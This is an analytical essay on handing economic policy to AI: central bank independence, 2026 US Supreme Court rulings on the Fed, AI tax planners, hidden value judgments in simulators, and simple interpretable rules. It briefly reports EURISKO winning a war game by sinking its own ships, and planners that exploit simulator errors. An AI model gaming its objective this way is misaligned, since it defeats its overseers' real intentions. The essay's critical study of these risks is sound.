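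Later research followed countries over time, which gives better evidence than a single comparison. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where central banks had greater legal independence, with a stronger effect in more democratic countries. However, a government may reform its central bank just when it has also decided to lower inflation by other means.

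Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) comes closer to isolating a cause. Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary conversation, he used President Nixon's well-documented campaign to make Fed chair Arthur Burns loosen policy before the 1972 election. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7 to 8 percent over the next decade without a lasting gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one unusual president, but it agrees with the theory and with most of the later cross-country work, and the case that political control raises inflation is reasonably strong.

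The costs of lower inflation can fall unevenly. Michaël Aklin, Andreas Kern and Mario Negre (2021), in *Does Central Bank Independence Increase Inequality?*, argue that independence widened income gaps by limiting governments' welfare spending, encouraging them to deregulate finance and weakening workers' bargaining power. Many countries adopted independence alongside other market reforms, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The mechanism in Rogoff's model is simpler. When a conservative central banker lets output fall by 2.7 percent instead of 2 percent, the people who lose their jobs bear most of the extra loss.

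### The conflict over the Federal Reserve

McCallum's question of how firmly a government can bind itself has become a legal one in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced the dismissal of Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump cited allegations, which Cook denies, that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before joining the Fed.

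The Supreme Court decided two related cases on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's memo *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, the Court reasoned that officials who exercise executive power are the president's deputies and must be accountable to the president, who must therefore be free to remove them.

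The same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Fed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it voted five to four to let Governor Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that "cause" for removal requires a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

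The majority justified the exception with history. It said the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and then realized it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. Congress's reasoning was essentially the commitment argument that Kydland and Prescott made two centuries later. The Court placed the Fed in the same tradition as the early national banks, which had also been largely free of presidential control.

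It remains uncertain how secure the Fed's exception is. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far, and reports that Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors keep their protection from removal. The Court also did not decide whether Trump has sufficient cause to remove Cook.

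Trump has continued to try to fire Lisa Cook. In August 2026 the White House gave her three weeks to answer a charge of "gross negligence", according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). It then set up a committee of three administration officials to recommend whether to fire her. In November Cook declined to appear at the committee's December hearing. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

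The Fed has meanwhile acted against the president's wishes. Under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump chose, it raised its main interest rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, to about 3.9 percent. ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026) reports that in early December investors expected another increase. The Fed's willingness to raise rates suggests that the legal protection still works, but it doesn't rule out that pressure has had an effect. Prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 percent in the year to September, well above the target, and a Fed under no pressure might have raised rates sooner. Trump has also acknowledged calling Warsh before rate decisions, the kind of contact that Drechsel's study counted.

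The rulings would make it harder to copy the Fed in American tax policy. Congress could create an agency to run an AI planner, but after *Slaughter* it probably could not protect the agency's head from dismissal. Without that protection, a president who disliked the planner's tax rates could replace the officials who control it. The Court left room for an exception for functions that the executive branch has not traditionally performed. Congress, rather than the executive branch, has always set tax rates, but that history supports leaving the decision with Congress and offers no early example of an independent body that set taxes.

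### AI as a central banker

Interest rates are a natural place to test whether an AI can replace expert judgment in economic policy, because the central bank has few instruments and statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning*, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer (2021) trained a program to set interest rates in models estimated from US data for 1987 to 2007. Its rules did better than common formulas such as the Taylor rule, and better than the rates the Fed set. In one version, they reduced the central bank's loss by more than 43 percent.

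Hinterlang and Tänzer assumed that the economy would have responded the same way under different policies. This is a strong assumption because, as in the inflation-bias model, people's expectations depend on how they think the central bank will behave. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore not hold under another.

An AI would have an advantage as Rogoff's conservative central banker. A president who wants an appointee with an L of 0.1 has to guess a candidate's L from speeches and past votes, while a programmer can write 0.1 into the AI's objective. An AI also has no mortgage that a president could investigate and no career to protect. But someone could change the number in minutes without having to show cause, so the AI's independence would depend entirely on the legal protection of the people allowed to change its objective.

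Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has studied the use of AI in central banking for several years. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Central Banker* (2020), Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann imagine a Bank of England bot, "BoB", and expect it to handle routine supervision of banks well. They worry more about financial crises, which are rare and differ from one another, so an AI has few useful examples to learn from. They also cite EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that won a naval war game partly by sinking its own slowest ships, which a human admiral would have known was unacceptable without being told.

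Danielsson's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker* (2023) turns these concerns into questions about any task a central bank might automate. Is there enough data, and do the rules stay fixed? Can anyone state the objective clearly? Does the central bank decide alone, or together with other authorities? Can people assign responsibility for mistakes, and would a mistake be catastrophic? An ordinary interest rate decision has a clear objective but limited data. At eight meetings a year, thirty years provide only 240 decisions, very few of them made during a crisis.

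Central banks use AI mainly for support. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in a September 2025 lecture that the bank was using AI to help with research and analysis but not to set monetary policy. *Governance of AI Adoption in Central Banks* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, focuses on managing the risks of such uses, including leaks of confidential information. Central banks meet the conditions for delegation better than almost any other economic authority, so their caution is a reason for a finance ministry to hesitate before delegating decisions to AI.

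### Whether taxation meets the conditions

An AI tax planner would have a clearer mandate than the Fed. The planner's objective is a formula, so everyone can see exactly how it weighs one person's income against another's. Fed officials have to decide for themselves how many jobs to risk for lower inflation, and they may never state the weights they use.

Measuring success is harder. Suppose a ministry adopts the planner's tax schedule because the simulator predicts a 5 percent rise in equality times productivity, and the score rises by only 2 percent. The schedule may be flawed, or a recession abroad may have reduced incomes. Central banks face the same difficulty when oil prices jump, but they can change policy at their next meeting. A tax change can affect careers and investment for decades, and detailed income data often arrive more than a year late.

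The largest difference is that people mostly share the goal of low inflation but disagree about the goals of taxation. In the inflation-bias model, everyone has the same long-run interest in low inflation because higher average inflation brings no extra output. Actual disinflations create winners and losers, but few people want 8 percent inflation for its own sake. People's interests in taxation conflict even in the long run and with perfect information, as in the choice between the two plans for a society of four. Tucker's condition about distribution therefore rules out giving an independent agency general control over redistribution, and Alesina and Tabellini's point about compensating losers supports the same conclusion.

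Supporters of an AI planner can reply that the legislature makes the distributional choice when it writes the objective, and the planner only carries it out. The reply is good if legislators have seen the tax rates that each objective leads to. A legislature that picked one of the AI Economist's two formulas without seeing the resulting tax rates would have delegated part of the distributional choice to the planner, regardless of the statute's wording.

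Central banks also have to give reasons. The Fed issues a statement after each meeting and detailed minutes three weeks later, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. The Bank of England publishes how each committee member voted. Legislators can ask a governor why the committee did not act three months earlier, and judge whether the answer makes sense. With an AI planner, they could ask an official to rerun it with different assumptions, which a governor can't do with a past decision. But someone would still have to explain why the ministry trusted the simulator.

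The threat of removal also works differently for a program. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, bureaucrats work hard because they want a good professional reputation, and Tucker expects public esteem to motivate central bankers. A program has neither motive, so these incentives have to apply to the officials who run it and the company that supplies it. The Fed dispute shows how hard it is to get them right. Officials who are too easy to dismiss will set the planner's objective to suit whoever can fire them, but voters may have no remedy for years of bad tax policy if officials are too hard to dismiss.

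Parts of taxation do resemble monetary policy. A government that promises a 20 percent tax on profits from new factories will be tempted to raise it to 40 percent once the factories are built, because firms can't easily move them. Firms foresee this and build less. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem again, and an independent authority could help solve it. An AI planner that searched for the best tax each year, taking existing factories as given, would make it worse.

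Blinder argued for going further in a 1997 article in Foreign Affairs, *Is Government Too Political?* Tax policy, like monetary policy, is technical, has effects that take years to appear, and tempts politicians to favor the short run. Blinder suggested that elected politicians could make the basic value judgments, such as how progressive the system should be, and leave the details to independent experts. An AI planner could have an even narrower task. A legislature could fix how much revenue to collect from each tenth of the population, ranked by income, and ask the planner to find the taxes that raise it with the least damage to output. This would remove most of the conflict between rich and poor, though homeowners and renters with the same income could still have conflicting interests.

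Governments that want expertise in distributional policy have usually asked for advice and kept the decision. Britain's Low Pay Commission, made up of employers, worker representatives and independent experts, recommends the level of the minimum wage, and ministers decide whether to adopt it. Ministers also set the commission's goal, which for several years was a minimum wage of two-thirds of median earnings by 2024. The commission gathers evidence and publishes its reasons. A finance ministry could give an AI planner's proposals to a similar body, whose members could question the model and refuse to recommend its proposals.

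## Value judgments inside the simulated economy

A commission reviewing an AI planner's tax proposal could find the welfare weights in a line or two of the objective. The simulator would be harder to review because it contains dozens of settings that look like facts about the economy. Many are guesses, since nobody knows exactly how people would respond to a tax they have never paid. Someone still has to make each guess, and a wrong one will hurt some people more than others.

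### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument about it. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want very strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but could accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

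Rudner focused on when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of the pollutant dioxin to argue that the same problem arises earlier, when researchers choose a method and classify their data.

Suppose, for example, that a government wants as much tax revenue as possible from top earners, so g, the weight on their welfare, is zero. Economists can't tell whether the elasticity of top incomes is 0.25 or 1. The formula gives a top rate of 73 percent if it is 0.25 and 40 percent if it is 1. The table shows how much of the attainable revenue each rate would raise, assuming that the elasticity and the shape of the top income distribution stay the same at every rate.

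| True elasticity | Revenue at a 40% rate | Revenue at a 54% rate | Revenue at a 73% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 56% |

A government that wrongly assumes an elasticity of 1 loses about a quarter of the revenue it could have raised, which benefits top earners and harms people who depend on public services. A government that wrongly assumes an elasticity of 0.25 loses 44 percent, and top earners are worse off too. An economist who enters a single elasticity in the simulator chooses which of these errors to risk.

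Some philosophers reject Rudner's argument. Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Isaac Levi held that values should influence what we do but not what we believe. Henschen contends in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have refuted neither objection. The dispute matters less for a tax planner than for pure science, because the planner recommends an action, and even Levi accepts that values should influence action.

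### Who is in the economy and what they want

The AI Economist simulates an economy of four or ten agents. All of them can work, so the planner never had to account for children, pensioners or people too ill to earn.

The small population also affects what the planner learns about taxing high earners. In the four-worker version, only the most skilled worker earns enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate in that bracket was higher, the top earner bought fewer materials from the others, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. The poorer workers had hardly anyone else to sell to because of how many workers the researchers had included and how skilled they had made each one, so this result is weak evidence that taxing the rich hurts the poor.

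The researchers also decided what the workers want. A worker's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins, η is 0.23 and L is total labor. Labor is a linear cost, which means that the hundredth house takes as much out of a worker as the first. Zheng and colleagues made a different choice in a simpler one-step economy that they used to check their method. There the cost of labor rises with hours to the power of 3.5, so each additional hour is harder than the one before.

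These choices largely determine how strongly people respond to tax. For a worker who can work any number of hours at a fixed wage and gets no rebate, the elasticity is (1 − 0.23)/0.23 = 3.3 with the linear cost, and 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4 with the rising cost and the one-step economy's utility function. With the American income distribution and g at zero, the top-rate formula would give rates of 17 percent and 62.5 percent respectively. Workers in the full simulation respond less than the elasticity of 3.3 implies, because they run out of time and materials.

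### How strongly people respond to tax

Zheng and colleagues measured how income responded to taxes in their four-worker economy by comparing total income under different tax rates, much as economists do with real data. They got an elasticity of about 0.87. They then tried a range of elasticities in the Saez tax formula and found that a value of about 3 produced the highest welfare.

They attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers, such as the top earner's purchases, which the formula leaves out. The value of 3 is therefore the number that best makes up for this omission, not a measure of anyone's behavior. A finance ministry could not find it the same way, because it would have to try many tax systems on a whole country. With American incomes and g at zero, using 3 instead of 0.87 would lower the best top rate from 43 to 18 percent.

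In research that Tacchetti and colleagues cite, optimal rates range from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the assumed elasticity. This makes it easy to hide a political preference in the choice of elasticity. To lower the recommended top rate from 73 to 40 percent, an official could openly raise g from 0 to 0.75. Raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 would have the same effect, and most legislators would leave that choice to the economists.

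The elasticity depends on tax law as well as human nature. High earners report less income when taxes rise partly because they can move it into forms that the law taxes lightly. Closing those loopholes lowers the elasticity, so using a fixed value in a simulator means assuming that the loopholes are permanent.

Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids the Lucas critique, the warning that data gathered under one policy can be a poor guide to behavior under another because people adapt. The simulated workers do relearn their behavior when taxes change, but they can choose only among actions the researchers programmed, and their preferences never change.

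### How much the future counts

Both the workers and the planner discount future rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step. With 100 steps in a tax year, they value a gain one year away at 82 percent of the same gain today, equivalent to an annual interest rate of 22 percent. The simulation ends after ten years. If a ministry kept this discount factor in a richer model, an extra $100 that a child earned 15 years later because of better schooling would count as $5. Engineers often choose a discount factor to make training stable, and may not think of it as a judgment about future generations. Karten and colleagues gave the planner in the LLM Economist an objective with no discounting.

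Climate economists have argued about this choice for two decades. They commonly use the formula

discount rate = δ + η × growth

where δ is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it lies in the future, and η is inequality aversion, which matters because people in a growing economy will be richer later. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, the discount rate was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), preferred a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which gives 5.5 percent with growth of 2 percent. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth preventing at a cost of about $250 today. At Nordhaus's rate it is worth about $5.

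Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting gradually. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own climate model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them, and he discounted the welfare of future people only for the chance that humanity might die out. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people earn on investments. Economists can measure those returns, but they can't determine from them whether a government should weigh the welfare of future generations the way investors weigh future income.

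### What the model leaves out

Workers' skills never change in the AI Economist, so high taxes can't discourage anyone from training, and redistribution can't help a poor worker's child learn a trade. Leaving out these effects could bias the planner toward too much redistribution or too little, and the simulation provides no way to tell which.

All tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares, and this assumption does a great deal to make the planner's taxes look fair. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, its marginal rates were above 50 percent at all incomes and as high as 80 percent for lower earners, which they call regressive and unlikely to be politically palatable. (Zheng and colleagues describe the rates outside three brackets as "low", so the two accounts agree only if a rate above 50 percent can count as low.)

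A high tax rate on low incomes can still help the poor if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. Suppose two workers earn 20 and 180 coins and pay a flat tax of 80 percent. The poorer one pays 16 coins, receives a rebate of 80 and ends up with 84. If the government spent the revenue on debt interest instead, the same worker would keep only 4. A ministry that copied the planner's rates without the rebate would adopt a very different policy.

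In the experiment with human volunteers, Zheng and colleagues had to remove trading because they could not build a usable interface for it, and they cut the bracket boundaries to a third because people produced less than the AI workers did. Some players blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the AI workers had not learned to do.

The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which is the kind of decision about data that Douglas had in mind. They had a reasonable explanation, since some players had lost their connection or never moved. But if a tax had led people to give up or sabotage each other, the cutoff would also have removed the evidence of that.

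### Citizens played by language models

Using a language model to play the citizens introduces further assumptions. Karten and colleagues drew the traits of the workers in the LLM Economist from separate census totals rather than from real combinations of traits, so the workers reproduce the links between traits only approximately. If 10 percent of a population is poor, 10 percent is disabled and 4 percent is both, independent draws would put one poor and disabled person among 100 workers instead of four. That would undercount people with several disadvantages at once, who are often those who most need help from a tax system.

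In one version, the model also decides whether each worker is satisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfaction reduces the worker's utility. A simulated entrepreneur wanted to keep at least 65 cents of the next dollar earned and pay less than 25 percent of income in tax overall. Simulated teachers were satisfied across a wide range of working hours, but entrepreneurs became dissatisfied above 50 hours a week. The planner then lowered the top rate by five percentage points. A stereotype about entrepreneurs may have contributed to that cut, because their dissatisfaction counted as a loss of welfare.

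In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. When they asked a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers often resembled what outsiders think about that group more than what its members say about themselves. The answers also varied less than those of real members. A planner relying on simulated citizens like these could conclude that a reform suits disabled people in general when it suits only the most typical among them.

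Chupilkin found that models were optimistic when scoring economic policies from 0 to 100. They sometimes gave 100 but never 0, and the average was 61. Chupilkin asked the models for their own assessments rather than asking them to play a role, so simulated citizens may not share this optimism. If they did, they would understate hardship.

More data may not solve the problem for every group. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. The paper advises policymakers to expect low average accuracy and large subgroups for which the models consistently do badly. It also describes the inductive risk in interpreting such results, since too much faith in prediction can harm the people a policy is meant to help and too little can lead governments to give up useful tools.

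### Testing and opening up the assumptions

The most direct safeguard is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers change an assumption, rerun the simulation and check whether the conclusion holds. In their COVID-19 study, Trott and colleagues varied how much restrictions raised unemployment and how much they slowed infection. The AI's policies scored higher than the real ones for most combinations, and lost their advantage only when the researchers changed these effects by a large amount.

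This is useful evidence, but it covers two numbers in a model with many other assumptions. In every run, the pandemic and unemployment affected all groups alike, and infections never crossed state lines. For early 2021, the model accounted for 54 percent of the variation in unemployment and only 35 percent of the variation in deaths. Trott and colleagues had also fitted the model to data from all of 2020, which governors did not have in March of that year. Since the test tracked one national score, it could not show whether a policy protected office workers at the expense of waiters.

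Building several rival models tests more than changing the numbers in one model does. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes exploratory modeling, which starts from the idea that many models are plausible. Its purpose is to find the conditions under which a policy succeeds or fails.

In the top-rate example, a cautious government might choose a 54 percent rate because it raises at least 90 percent of the attainable revenue under either elasticity, though it maximizes revenue under neither. A government that considered an elasticity of 0.25 four times as likely as 1, and wanted the highest average revenue, would choose about 66 percent if it started from the American rate of 42.5 percent. Rival models show the possible consequences of each rate, but legislators still have to decide how cautious to be. The models may also all omit the same factor, especially if the same economists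 built them.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Zheng and colleagues released their simulator as open-source code. They also urge anyone who uses it to publish a model card, a short document that describes a trained model and the ethical issues it raises. They warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. Open code makes such manipulation harder, but a reader may not see what the settings imply. The published settings include an η of 0.23 and a fixed labor cost for each action, but not the elasticity of 3.3 that a free choice of hours would produce.

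People who will live under a rule can notice omissions that programmers miss. A home carer could point out that the simulated workers have nobody to look after, and a waiter could point out that tips go unreported. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports on a year of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The simulations became useful more because the design process built trust than because they were technically accurate. During that process, flaws in the simulation prompted team members to explain what they knew from experience. But the team members were emergency planners, not the students who would have to follow their plans.

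Consulting the affected public on a tax simulator would be harder, because people have a stake in the assumptions. High earners would benefit if the ministry assumed a high elasticity, and few people of any income know the true figure. A public review is therefore better suited to deciding who and what the model should include than to estimating its numbers.

### Whether human policy models are any better

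Supporters of AI planners can reply that conventional policy analysis contains the same hidden choices. Tacchetti and colleagues say more generally that ethical problems arise whenever governments use data or algorithms to make policy. The Saez formula leaves out interactions between workers, and official revenue forecasts depend on an assumed elasticity. A minister who sets a tax by instinct also has beliefs about how people will respond but never has to write them down, and in that respect a published simulator is an improvement.

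The reply is weaker on how errors affect the result. Economists typically use a model to compare a handful of proposals, whereas a planner searches for whatever scores highest. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as comparing billions of designs. A rule can score well because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Suppose 1,000 tax schedules are actually equally good, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The winner will look about three points better than it is, and this overestimate grows as the planner tries more schedules.

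A ministry can reduce the danger by testing the winning tax schedule in a simulator the planner has never used, preferably one built by economists who disagree with the first team about how people respond to taxes.

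## Limiting the AI to simple rules

A planner that chooses among fewer rules has fewer chances to exploit the simulator's mistakes. A legislature could therefore restrict an AI planner to rules that a citizen could read, such as a short formula or a table of tax brackets. But the best simple rule may do less good than the best rule of any kind.

### The price of simplicity

An unrestricted planner looks for the rule φ with the highest welfare score W(φ) among all possible rules. A restricted planner looks only within a small rule class R. The price of simplicity is the welfare lost through the restriction:

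price of R = (highest W among all rules) − (highest W among rules in R)

Suppose an employment office has to send each of four jobseekers to either a computer course or a vocational course, and wants them to work as many months as possible in total over the following year.

| Jobseeker's age | Months of work after the computer course | Months of work after the vocational course |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 5 |
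| 35 | 6 | 7 |
| 45 | 5 | 4 |
| 55 | 4 | 6 |

Without restrictions, the office picks the better course for each person, and the total is 8 + 7 + 5 + 6 = 26 months. If the law allows only a single age cutoff, the office can send everyone under 50 to the computer course and everyone else to the vocational course. The total is then 8 + 6 + 5 + 6 = 25, a loss of one month compared with no restrictions. If everyone has to take the same course, the best total is 23, a loss of three months.

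A cutoff at 30 also gives a total of 25 months. The 35-year-old loses a month under a cutoff at 50, and the 45-year-old loses one under a cutoff at 30, so two equally simple rules with the same total can harm different people. The loss from restricting the AI to simple rules also depends on the objective. If the office wanted to maximize the lowest number of months anyone works instead of the total, the cutoff at 50 would do as well as the best unrestricted rule, because the worst-off person works five months under both.

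*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) used records of people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003 to estimate how much employment is lost by assigning courses with simple rules. A complex program that chose a course for each person led to an estimated 18.17 months of employment over the next 31 months. A decision tree, which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions about age, past earnings and qualifications, led to 17.88 months, about nine days less. The true loss is probably smaller, because the complex program appears to have chosen courses using the same estimates that were later used to score its choices.

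However, the tree did hardly better than the even simpler rule of sending everyone to a computer course. That rule led to 17.87 months of work per person, less than a day short of the tree's result. Caseworkers' actual decisions led to only 14.53 months, but the caseworkers had limited budgets and left three-quarters of people without any course, while the other rules gave everyone a place.

### Simple rules that planners have learned

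The AI Economist sets taxes through seven brackets, a type of rule that taxpayers already know. Researchers can also check how well a planner searches for the best rates within these brackets. Rawat reports that in a one-step economy with a known best schedule, the planner's rates matched that schedule to within statistical noise. Workers can use the brackets to calculate this year's tax, but the brackets don't help them predict next year's because a neural network picks new rates every year based on its observations of the economy.

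In the COVID-19 study, Trott and colleagues simplified the decision process itself. Their simulated governors used a log-linear rule, which turns weighted sums into probabilities. The probability that state i chooses level j, out of ten levels of strictness, is

p(j) = exp(Σₖ oₖWₖⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / Z

where oₖ is an observation such as the number of infections, Wₖⱼ is the weight that connects it to level j, bᵢⱼ is the state's fixed leaning toward that level, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. All states share the same weights W. If the weight on infections is 0.7 higher for level 8 than for level 3, one more unit of infections doubles the odds of level 8 relative to level 3, whatever the other observations are. Readers can therefore examine the effect of each observation separately.

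Most of the learned weights made sense. The rule favored stricter levels as infections rose, and looser ones as more people recovered or received vaccines. But it also shifted strongly toward looser restrictions as time passed, regardless of conditions. The planner may have learned this from the simulator, where vaccines always arrived on schedule in January 2021 and each training run ended after 540 days. In a real pandemic with a delayed vaccine, the rule would have pushed states to reopen anyway. Trott and colleagues suggest that practitioners could reduce or remove the rule's reliance on elapsed time. Finding the same flaw in a large neural network would have been much harder.

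The main comparison sets this rule against the policies governments actually adopted, not against a more complex planner. The 4.7 percent gain in federal welfare therefore doesn't measure how much welfare was lost by limiting the rule to a log-linear form.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the Democratic AI planner's lack of memory as a deliberate limit on its power, which makes its rule easier to explain and display. Koster and colleagues show the rule on a chart. One axis shows the fraction of their coins that the head player contributes, the other shows the same fraction for the tail players, and the color shows how the rule splits the fund between them.

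The chart doesn't show what happens when the three tail players contribute different amounts. The rule treats a player who contributes nothing after nine generous rounds the same as one who has never contributed.

The planner in the common-pool game did have a memory. It typically withheld resources for one to five rounds from players who had returned nothing, then drew them back in with a generous offer. The simple rule that Koster and colleagues wrote to imitate it looks back only one round. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, with

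equal part = (pool / 200)^22

where 200 is the size of a full pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 the equal part is 32 percent, at 180 it is 10 percent, and at 100 it is practically zero. In its first test with real players, before the planner was retrained, this formula produced about as much as the planner did. A legislature could enact a formula like this one and leave the neural network in the laboratory.

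### Short programs and pruned trees

Language models can also write simple rules directly. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had models propose short programs, tested the programs, and asked the models to improve the best ones. One problem they studied resembles a sale of two fishing licenses to four people who each want one. The two highest bidders win, and each pays the third-highest bid. The model's rule should then refund as much of this money as possible to the four bidders without giving anyone a reason to bid dishonestly.

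A formula from earlier research refunds each person half of the lowest bid among the other three. If the bids are $90, $70, $40 and $20, the winners pay $80 in total, the three highest bidders each get $10 back, and the lowest bidder gets $20. Anyone can see from the formula that people can't raise their own refund by changing their bid.

If people value a license at anywhere from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, the winners pay $80 on average. The earlier human-designed formula refunded about $49 of this, the best short program $59 and a neural network $63. The program therefore refunded about $10 more than the human formula, and the loss from using it instead of the neural network was about 5 percent. In a second problem, an auction designed to maximize revenue, the loss from using a short program was only about half a percent.

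Researchers can also train a complex policy and then simplify it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that decision trees extracted from trained policies often remain too complex for people to understand. Their method tries small cuts to the tree and reruns the policy to measure how each one affects performance, which leaves a record that an auditor can follow. They tested it on standard control problems, not economic ones.

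*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) comes closer to public policy. It reduces a learned policy for maintaining bridges to a single question with two possible answers. A highway agency could then add its own rule, such as requiring a major repair whenever more than 10 percent of a bridge element is in the worst state. A legislature could add an exemption to a learned tax rule in the same way.

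### The Taylor rule

The best-known simple rule in economic policy came from a person. John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice*, proposed this formula for the Federal Reserve's interest rate:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above that level, the interest rate is 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 percent. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

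Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically, and the Fed has never bound itself to it. The formula serves mainly as a benchmark. In September 2026, US inflation excluding food and energy was 3.3 percent. At that inflation rate and with an output gap of zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 5.95 percent, while the Fed's rate was about 3.9 percent. A member of Congress could ask the Fed to explain the difference. The Fed might reply that the first number in the formula, the normal interest rate after inflation, should now be 0.5 instead of 2. That would lower the result to 4.45 percent, and the two sides could then argue about the remaining gap.

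### The case for simple rules

People can plan around a rule when they can calculate its result. A firm can work out its tax before it builds a factory, and a jobseeker can check whether an official applied an age cutoff correctly. Officials also make fewer mistakes when a rule needs three facts about a person instead of a hundred. Liu and colleagues add that experts can test readable rules before anyone uses them, and can sometimes prove that a rule will always be fair or safe in some specified sense.

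Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, doubts that simple models are usually less accurate than complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she describes a three-line rule based on age, sex and past offenses that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. When data are noisy, she argues, many different models fit them about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple rule before settling for a complex one. But Rudin's argument is about prediction, and the neural network's 5 percent lead in the license problem shows that a planner can't count on finding a simple rule that performs as well as a complex one.

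The loss in performance that a simulator shows for simple rules may also not be real. Suppose a complex tax schedule scores 105 in the simulator and a simple one scores 103, but the simulator overrates the complex schedule by 3 points and the simple one by 1, so both would really score 102. The complex schedule is likely to be overrated more because it is chosen from a larger set of candidates. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good tax schedules, cutting the number to 10 would halve the overestimate, from about 3 points to about 1.5. Limiting the AI to a small class of rules doesn't remove the problem, though, as the pandemic rule's reliance on elapsed time shows.

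### The case against them

A rule that wasted even 1 percent of a $390 billion social budget would cost $3.9 billion a year.

Simple rules can also be easier to game. Suppose a tax takes 50 percent of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 percent of the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in total. A worker who moves all of that income into the second year pays 50 + 20 = 70. A tax on average income over the two years would charge both workers the same, but the tax authority would have to keep track of past income. Complicated rules can be gamed too, since people with good accountants can learn to exploit them while everyone else struggles to understand them.

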